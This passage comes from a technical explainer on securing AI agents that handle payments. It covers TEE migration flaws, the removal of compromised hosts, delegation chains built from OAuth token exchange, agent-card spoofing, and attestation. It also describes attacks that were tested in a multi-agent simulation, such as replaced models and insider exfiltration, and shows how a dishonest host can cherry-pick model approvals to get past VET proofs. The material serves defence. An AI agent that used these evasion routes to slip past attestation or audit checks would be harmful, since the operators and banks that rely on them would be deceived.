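6. E continues on the new server. Any remaining memory can follow afterwards.

TDX allows only one of the two virtual machines to run at any moment, so a proper move doesn't create a second agent. The provider can still start another virtual machine from the same original files, because this rule covers only the move.

Swidowski and colleagues, who reviewed the design for Google with Intel's help, found a serious flaw in step 4's preparations. An attacker who controlled the destination server could interrupt the import of E's settings and call a different start-up function with an invalid value. That function switched E into debugging mode before it failed. The import then continued, and the attacker could read everything in E. An attacker could also do this on a single server by starting a move and never finishing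 it. Intel has fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-30513, which has a severity of 7.9 out of 10. The review did not cover the migration machines' code, which was not ready.

AMD's SEV-SNP gives this job to a "migration agent", which is another protected virtual machine, not an AI agent. According to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024), the attestation report shows that a virtual machine has a migration agent, but AMD doesn't specify how the migration agent must behave. The bank would therefore have to judge the migration agent's software too.

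E doesn't detect its own move. Its memory arrives intact, with its signing key and its open connections, so A could go on talking to E without any sign that the hardware underneath had changed. But the evidence that A accepted describes the old server. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that the platform's identifier depends on the hardware, so the verifier has to hear about the move or keep requesting new evidence. After a move, E has to prove again:

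- that the new processor is genuine, has current firmware and is on the company's approved list
- that the connections it kept open now end on that processor
- that the new server is in a permitted place, if the bank cares about location

The issuer then replaces E's credential, which names the old hardware. E must also check its lease before it sends anything, because the lease may have expired during the pause.

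Swidowski and colleagues advised customers who did not yet have Intel's fix to use the attestation report to confirm that migration was disabled, and to review their migration policies carefully even after they had the fix. For the payment core, the company should leave migration off permanently. Because the core is small, the company can easily start a new one on another host, admit it in the normal way, hand over the lease and shut down the old one.

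### Removing a compromised host

Suppose E fails a check while it holds the lease with number 42. An intruder on E can ignore an order to shut down, so the company has to act on the machines around it:

1. The bank rejects E's key, and every other host closes its connections to E.
2. The issuer refuses to renew E's credential and enters the removal in the membership record. The company takes E's chip off the approved list.
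3. The coordinators grant number 43 to A, which registers it with the bank. They needn't wait for E's lease to end, because the bank now refuses 42.
4. The company blocks E's network traffic and its access to the key service. Spina and colleagues name both as responses to a failed check. Someone also saves E's logs and disk before anyone reinstalls the machine.
5. The company replaces every secret that E could read, including passwords, API keys and tokens.
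6. Staff compare all payments since E's last good check with the original invoices, and review what E wrote to the memory store.
7. The company reinstalls or replaces E and admits it as a new host with new keys.

Removing a coordinator needs more care. The two that remain must both agree to every lease until a replacement joins, and they should be the ones to approve the replacement. If the company instead sets up three new coordinators while the old ones are still running, each group can put a different host in charge.

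Waiting for an alarm may not be enough either. Messadi, Gerber and colleagues (2025) warn that in a service that runs for years, more machines will probably be compromised than the design can tolerate. Their system restores machines regularly, whether or not anyone has found a fault. The company can do the same by reinstalling one coordinator at a time.

### The longest exposure

The bank may act on step 1 within seconds, but other services that accept E's credential may never receive the notice. As with the repeated checks on host A, the worst case is a credential renewed just before the company detects the break-in:

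longest exposure = detection delay + remaining credential life

| Detection delay | One-hour credential | Five-minute credential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 61 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 24 hours | 25 hours | 24 hours 5 minutes |

Five-minute credentials cut the exposure by 90 per cent when detection takes a minute, but by less than 4 per cent when it takes a day. A company that discovers break-ins by reading logs the next morning should improve its detection before it shortens the lifetime of its credentials.

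The calculation assumes that services stop accepting a credential when it expires. Many check the expiry only when a connection opens, so an intruder who keeps a connection open could keep access for much longer. Each service should close connections when the credential used to open them expires.

Some of the damage will outlast the removal. The bank may be unable to recover a payment once the money has left the receiving account. Forough and colleagues note that agents accumulate sensitive information across sessions and hold credentials for other services, and the company can't take back information that an intruder obtained through E. Any authority that E passed to other agents may still be valid, and the company has to cancel it separately. False entries that E wrote also remain in the memory store with valid signatures. Restoring a version from before the break-in would remove the genuine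 entries made since then as well, so somebody has to check the later entries one by one.

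## Accepting agents from machines run by other owners

The company could reinstall E and replace its keys because it controlled E, but it can't do that to a machine that belongs to somebody else. Suppose the company starts paying suppliers abroad. Its invoice agent hands these payments to a currency agent run by a broker. The currency agent converts the money and hands the payment to a settlement agent run by a payment processor, and the settlement agent sends the order to the bank. The bank now has an order against the company's account from a machine that neither the bank nor the company has inspected.

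### Three ways to accept an outside agent

For each outside agent, the bank can demand evidence from the host and check the evidence itself. It can also accept a signed statement from the host's owner that the agent passed the owner's checks. Or it can ask for a proof of the agent's output that holds even if the host is dishonest.

| | Evidence from the host | The owner's signed result | Proof of the output |
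|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner reveals | Chip identities and measurements of its software | Little beyond the result | Selected parts of the agent's exchanges with its model and tools |
| What it costs | Checking software for each kind of hardware, and new reference values after every update | Almost nothing per request | Often a second or more of extra delay for each call to the model |
| What the bank assumes | The makers' keys are safe, and the owner has not attacked its own hardware | The owner is honest, and nobody has broken into its verifier or stolen its signing key | The party that certifies the proof is honest, and so are the services the agent calls |

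The broker has physical access to its own servers, and the attacks of 2025 needed little more than that, so evidence from the host is less safe than it looks. The bank also has to know what the measurements mean, and a hash of the broker's private software is of little use until someone the bank trusts has reviewed that software.

The bank can avoid both problems by accepting a signed result and trusting the broker outright. That may be reasonable if the broker has agreed to cover any losses. If it hasn't, the bank can ask for an outside auditor's signature.

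The result should include more detail than "pass". *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes separate statements about authority and execution. The authority statement records who delegated what, to whom and within which limits. The execution statement records what the agent did, which decision allowed it, and how much of the agent's activity the log captured. A log with no suspicious entries is weak evidence of good behavior if it recorded only half of the agent's actions. If an event is missing or contradictory, the recipient marks a gap, and another party can file a record that disputes it.

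### Finding the right agent

Before the invoice agent can hand over a payment, it has to find the currency agent. In Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a short file with its skills and connection details. Other agents can search the cards for a skill without knowing an agent's name. But anyone can write a card, so a thief could advertise a "currency agent" at the thief's own address.

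Red Hat's *Who’s really calling?* (2026) describes a defence in Kagenti, which manages AI agents on Kubernetes, a common system for running containers. Kagenti ties each card to the program that serves it:

1. Kagenti works out the SPIFFE name that the agent's program should have from the Kubernetes account it is supposed to run under.
2. When the agent is deployed, a helper program gets a certificate from SPIRE and signs the card with the matching key. It first puts the card into a standard form, so that harmless differences in layout don't break the signature.
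3. Kagenti checks the signature, reads the SPIFFE name from the certificate and compares it with the expected one.

If the names differ, Kagenti logs a warning but continues to trust the card in audit mode, and marks the card as untrusted in strict mode. It can also block all of an unverified agent's traffic except what Kubernetes needs to manage the agent.

A thief who copies the card to a program under another account, or changes the address in a signed card, fails the check. But any program that runs under the right account can pass. The signature shows only who published the list of skills, not whether the agent has them. Red Hat acknowledges that someone who breaks into the system that builds the software could put an altered card into a genuine agent. To prevent this, it is exploring a second signature, added at build time with a tool called Sigstore. Detailed rules about who may call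 an agent are still to come, and none of this is part of a supported product.

All these checks take place inside one owner's cluster. To use them on the broker's card, the company needs the broker's root certificates from a source it trusts. The obvious time to exchange certificates is when the two firms sign their contract.

### Authority from Maria to the bank

The currency agent also needs permission to act. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can exchange one OAuth token for another. It allows impersonation, where the new token names only the user and the recipient can't tell that an agent is involved. It also allows delegation, where the token names both the user and the agent, and the bank should insist on this option.

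Suppose Maria, an accountant, approves a payment of 5,000 euros to a supplier. Her login produces a token in her name. The invoice agent sends that token and its own credential to an authorisation server, which checks both and issues a new token with Maria in the "sub" (subject) field and the invoice agent in the "act" (actor) field. The currency agent and the settlement agent then make the same kind of exchange in turn, and each exchange nests the earlier actors one level deeper in the "act" field.

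| Token after | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors, latest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's login | Maria | None | None |
| First exchange | Maria | Invoice agent | None |
| Second exchange | Maria | Currency agent | Invoice agent |
| Third exchange | Maria | Settlement agent | Currency agent, invoice agent |

According to *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), the most common setup mistake is to check whether the incoming token was meant for the final destination. Maria's token was meant for the invoice agent, so the server has to check that the token names the invoice agent as its intended recipient.

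The final token can also carry the permitted actions, the intended recipient and an expiry time. It contains no information about the software running at any step, because the exchange doesn't require any. Each agent proves only that it holds a valid credential, so an intruder's replacement program that could still use the credential would get the same token. Jones and colleagues leave the trust model to whoever deploys the standard. A server could therefore require attestation before issuing a token, but the bank couldn't assume that it had done so.

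The list of names is also weak evidence of which agents were involved. It includes the earlier actors for information only. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the path across several exchanges. If the processor runs the server that makes the last exchange, that server signs the whole list, so the bank has only the processor's word that the invoice agent was ever involved.

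The standard also doesn't require permissions to narrow at each step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a task can lose its context as it passes between agents. One agent summarises the user's request, the next gets only part of the summary, and the last calls a tool with a credential that identifies the program but not the user. The tool can authenticate the call but can't connect it to anything the user approved. The paper draws a remedy from a few early proposals, which it does not present as a consensus. The remedy is to keep the chain, narrow the permissions at every step, tie them to one task and leave an audit record. Maria's token should therefore allow one payment of 5,000 euros to one supplier, rather than payment of invoices in general.

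Several proposals try to make the chain itself verifiable:

- *HDP* (2026) keeps the whole history in one token, which each agent can extend and anyone can check offline. RFC 8693 needs a reachable server for every exchange.
- Prasad and colleagues define six versions of the chain. Some disclose the full path and others only part of it, which would suit a broker that doesn't want to reveal its suppliers.
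- Another draft submitted to the IETF has each visible actor sign its own step and the target it authorised, and links the signatures with hashes.

Another proposal, Transaction Tokens for Agents, preserves the user's identity across services, but according to *AIP* (2026) it works only where all the services share a trust domain. It would suit the invoice agent's own hosts better than the broker and the processor.

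Signatures at every step would stop the processor from inventing the invoice agent's part, unless it had the invoice agent's key. The signatures still wouldn't show which software had used each key.

### Cancelling authority

If Maria cancels the payment after the third exchange, the settlement agent's token may still be valid. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one, and cancelling one doesn't generally cancel the other.

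Highflame's *ZeroID*, an open-source identity service for agents, adds this link. When somebody revokes a token, ZeroID also revokes every token derived from it. It limits how many times agents can pass authority on, and no agent can grant a permission it doesn't hold.

A service that receives a ZeroID token can check it using ZeroID's public keys, which the service downloads and keeps for five minutes, so most checks need no network call. It can instead query the ZeroID server about the token on every request. This is slower but detects revocation, which the first method does not. Help Net Security's *ZeroID* notes that the receiving service chooses which method to use.

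A revoked token may still work after the five minutes, because revoking it leaves the signing key unchanged, so downloading the keys again has no effect. The token will keep passing the fast check until it expires, which could be an hour later under the limit in one of Highflame's examples. Highflame's promise of "full containment" from a single revocation therefore holds only where every service makes the live check.

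For payments, the bank should make the live check, and Highflame itself gives a payment gateway as the example of when to use it. If the ZeroID server is down, the bank should hold the order, since otherwise an attacker could knock the server offline and use revoked tokens. The fast check is fine for tasks like looking up an exchange rate, where an hour of unwanted access does little harm.

ZeroID also puts the acting agent in the subject field of its tokens and the party that delegated to it in the actor field, the reverse of the usual arrangement shown in the table above. A bank that read such a token in the usual way would wrongly conclude that the currency agent was working for the settlement agent. The bank should agree with every issuer on what each field means before it writes rules that depend on those fields.

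### Evidence along the chain

If tokens can't verify the software, perhaps each agent could attest the next one, but no current TEE architecture has a built-in way to combine the results along a chain. The invoice agent would attest the currency agent, which would attest the settlement agent, and the bank would accept the whole chain. Forough and colleagues call this problem compound attestation and count it among the most basic open problems in protected hardware for agents. Existing attestation is mainly designed for one verifier and one protected program.

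Suppose agent 1 has checked agent 2, and agent 2 has checked agent 3. Forough and colleagues argue that whether the user can then trust agent 3 depends on what each check established, how the agents delegate, and whether agent 2 had any authority to vouch for others. All three can go wrong in Maria's payment:

- The broker may "pass" any settlement agent that runs on genuine hardware, while the bank also wants approved software. Both would describe the result as a successful attestation.
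- The company may have allowed the broker to convert money but not to choose who settles the payment.
- The broker may have checked the processor at 8:00, and the company may have checked the broker at 9:00. At 9:05 the bank has a recent result about the broker, but the one about the processor is 65 minutes old.

Google avoids most of this among its own servers because one coordinator sets the reference values for all of them. The company, the broker and the processor have no such coordinator. A full solution would have to cover the integrity of each program, the origin of each result, freshness, revocation and the limits of each delegation, and still be quick to check. Forough and colleagues found no proposal that does all of this. Blockchain ledgers can help record where results came from, but they don't meet the other requirements.

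*Arca* (2026), a design for running containers in protected hardware, solves a smaller version of the problem by letting a verifier check one protected program through another. The first program puts the second one's public key and container image hash into its own evidence. (*Arca* calls the first program an agent, but no AI is involved.) A verifier that can't reach the second program can still learn from this evidence which program the first is vouching for. This works with two programs when the verifier knows what both should be. In Maria's payment, the bank would need to know what the software of three firms should be.

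Until somebody solves the general problem, the bank can ask for the original evidence from every agent in the chain. It can send one nonce down the chain and require each host to sign it together with a hash of the payment order. Each piece of evidence would then be recent and tied to this payment, which removes the third difficulty in the list and most of the first. This reduces privacy, because the broker and the processor both have to show the bank what they run. Firms that refuse could offer signed results instead, and the bank could set a lower payment limit for them.

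### Signed results in a simulation

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, by Nguyen and Husain, is a design for the second choice. Its tests are useful because they add one defence at a time. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which can certify only that organisation's agents. Two organisations that want to work together exchange public keys, with no shared authority above them. In the released software, the caller's organisation also signs a list of the approved model, tools and instructions. The recipient compares this list with the report from the caller's host, but a dishonest organisation can report the approved items even if its agent is running something else.

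The simulation had eight organisations, each with five agents that handled student records. It included 14 kinds of attack. The attackers included an outsider with no account, an insider who wanted to export every financial-aid record, a partner organisation that had been taken over, and an organisation that told another to mark a student as graduated. Most attacks ran 75 times, three times for each combination of five models and five wordings.

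| Defences in use | What the newest one checks | Attacks stopped | Clearest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 43% | The models themselves refused some requests |
| Identity | The request carries a valid signature | 49% | Outsider with no account: 20% to 100% |
| + Trust | A partner's authority issued the certificate, which is still valid | 61% | Stolen or forged certificate: 56% to 100% |
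| + Attestation | Model, tools and instructions match the approved ones | 76% | Replaced model: 0% to 100% |
| + Policy | Each database read or write is allowed | 84% | Unauthorised change at another organisation: 16% to 71% |

A fifth layer keeps a signed log and blocks nothing. It flagged one attack that the other layers mostly missed, a single request that combined private data from two offices. Blocking that pattern would also have blocked honest work. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the defences (92 per cent) as without them (91 per cent), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

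The rise from 43 to 84 per cent depends heavily on which attacks Nguyen and Husain chose. Nearly all of the gain from the identity layer comes from the outsider attack, where an 80-point improvement adds almost six points to the average across all 14 attacks. For three of the attacks, they ran only the baseline and the deciding layer and filled in the other values by reasoning. Across the 11 attacks they measured in full, the average rose from 40 to 80 per cent.

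The results are also fairly noisy. The share of insider attacks stopped fell from 96 to 81 per cent as the defences were added, and Nguyen and Husain offer no explanation other than chance. Four of the five models that judged the outcomes were also among the models being tested. The attack runs used only two of the eight organisations. No certificate crossed a real network, and no real company had to keep its revocation list up to date.

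The policy result is probably the most useful one for the bank. The receiving organisation refused the change to the student's record, regardless of the caller's credentials, because its own rule didn't allow outsiders to write. The bank can enforce Maria's 5,000-euro limit in the same way, without trusting what the broker says about its software. In the simulation, however, the rule applied to only one way of writing to the database, so the bank has to apply its limit to every route to the account.

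### VET and proofs that leave out the host

The third choice is meant to work even if the host is dishonest. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the host may swap the model, change the inputs, invent answers or hide the ones it dislikes. Its framework, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), is mainly for agents that call models and tools over the internet, with the host running only the program that connects them.

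Each agent in VET has an Agent Identity Document. For each model or tool the agent uses, the document lists the name and address, hashes of the code that formats requests and reads replies, and the information needed to check proofs. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document, so it identifies a fixed configuration rather than a running instance.

Each call to a model or tool produces a proof. The verifier checks every proof, then rebuilds the sequence of calls and checks that it is consistent. For example, the price a tool returned should match the price the model received. This lets VET detect evidence splicing for a single agent, because a genuine reply from somebody else's session wouldn't fit the sequence.

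Grigor and colleagues prove that the combined proof is sound against any attacker that every component proof can withstand:

attackers the agent can withstand = attackers the model's proof can withstand ∩ attackers each tool's proof can withstand

The symbol ∩ means "only those in both sets". If the model's proof relies on a notary and the price feed's proof relies on an Intel chip, an attacker who defeats either one may be able to forge part of the record.

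The framework accepts several kinds of proof.

| Kind of proof | Whom the bank has to trust | Best use | Time compared with a direct call |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE that runs the model or tool | The hardware maker | Models and tools on the owner's machines | 1 to 1.3 times |
| TEE that relays the call (a trusted proxy) | The hardware maker and the service called | Public data | About the same |
| Web proof | A notary and the service called | Calls that contain secrets | 2 to 5 times |
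| Several machines that repeat the work | A majority of them | Small programs that always give the same answer | One full run per machine |
| Cryptographic proof of the calculation | Nobody, if the mathematics is sound | Very small models | 100 to 10,000 times |

A web proof uses an ordinary encrypted connection to the model's provider, so the provider doesn't have to change anything. The host shares its side of the connection with a notary, and neither can complete the session alone. The notary can't read the messages, but at the end it signs a commitment to the conversation, which fixes the contents without revealing them. The host then shows the verifier only the parts the verifier needs and keeps its API key hidden.

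A trusted proxy is simpler. The host sends the call through a program in a TEE, which forwards it and signs a record of the traffic. But the proxy handles the text unencrypted, so a flaw in the TEE could expose the host's secrets as well as its results.

In tests with five commercial models, the proxy lengthened calls by up to about 20 per cent. A web proof added between 16 and 77 per cent to the time taken by the first message. The delay grew as the conversation got longer, because each request sends the whole history again. By the 32nd message, calls took between 1.9 and 7.9 times as long as direct ones.

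Grigor and colleagues say a message typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call, which is fair as an average. Over a 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5, a message took 4.2 seconds on average, against 1.8 seconds for a direct call. But by the last message, four of the five models were taking more than three times as long, and the overhead was greatest for the fastest models. An agent with long conversations would have to summarise its history now and then. The invoice agent could mostly avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for each invoice.

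They also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, to test the parts together. It collects prices from CoinGecko and forecasts from the prediction market Polymarket, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade, and places the order on an exchange with its proofs attached. The market data is public, so a trusted proxy handles it. The calls to Claude contain an API key and perhaps a private prompt, so they use web proofs. Averaged over 20 runs each, a proven decision took 5.8 seconds this way and 4.2 seconds when the proxy also handled the calls to Claude. The extra 1.6 seconds hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally or pays invoices. The test showed that the parts work together, but it didn't measure whether the trades were good.

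### What a valid VET proof leaves open

VET can prove that the named model service gave a particular answer to a particular request, but not that the answer was good. VET also relies on the model's provider being honest, so it wouldn't detect a provider that secretly served a cheaper model.

The host can also choose among genuine answers. Suppose the model approves a suspicious invoice only 10 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent. A dishonest host can ask 20 times and submit only an approval. Its chance of getting at least one is:

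1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The proof for that approval is genuine, but the bank never sees the refusals. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this, claiming only to authenticate individual outputs. They treat an agent that its host can't covertly steer as a goal for later work.

VET has no freshness check either, so a host could resubmit last month's approval. Grigor and colleagues suggest timestamps or public random values. A bank that takes part directly could require the request to the model to include the invoice number and a nonce from the bank, and accept each nonce only once. This would stop the replay but not the 20 attempts, since the host could use the same nonce in all of them.

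The framework so far covers only one model that calls its tools in sequence, so it doesn't cover Maria's chain of three agents. The broker could use it for the currency agent's own decisions, and the bank would then no longer have to trust the broker's host to report those decisions truthfully. The bank would still have to enforce the payment limit itself.
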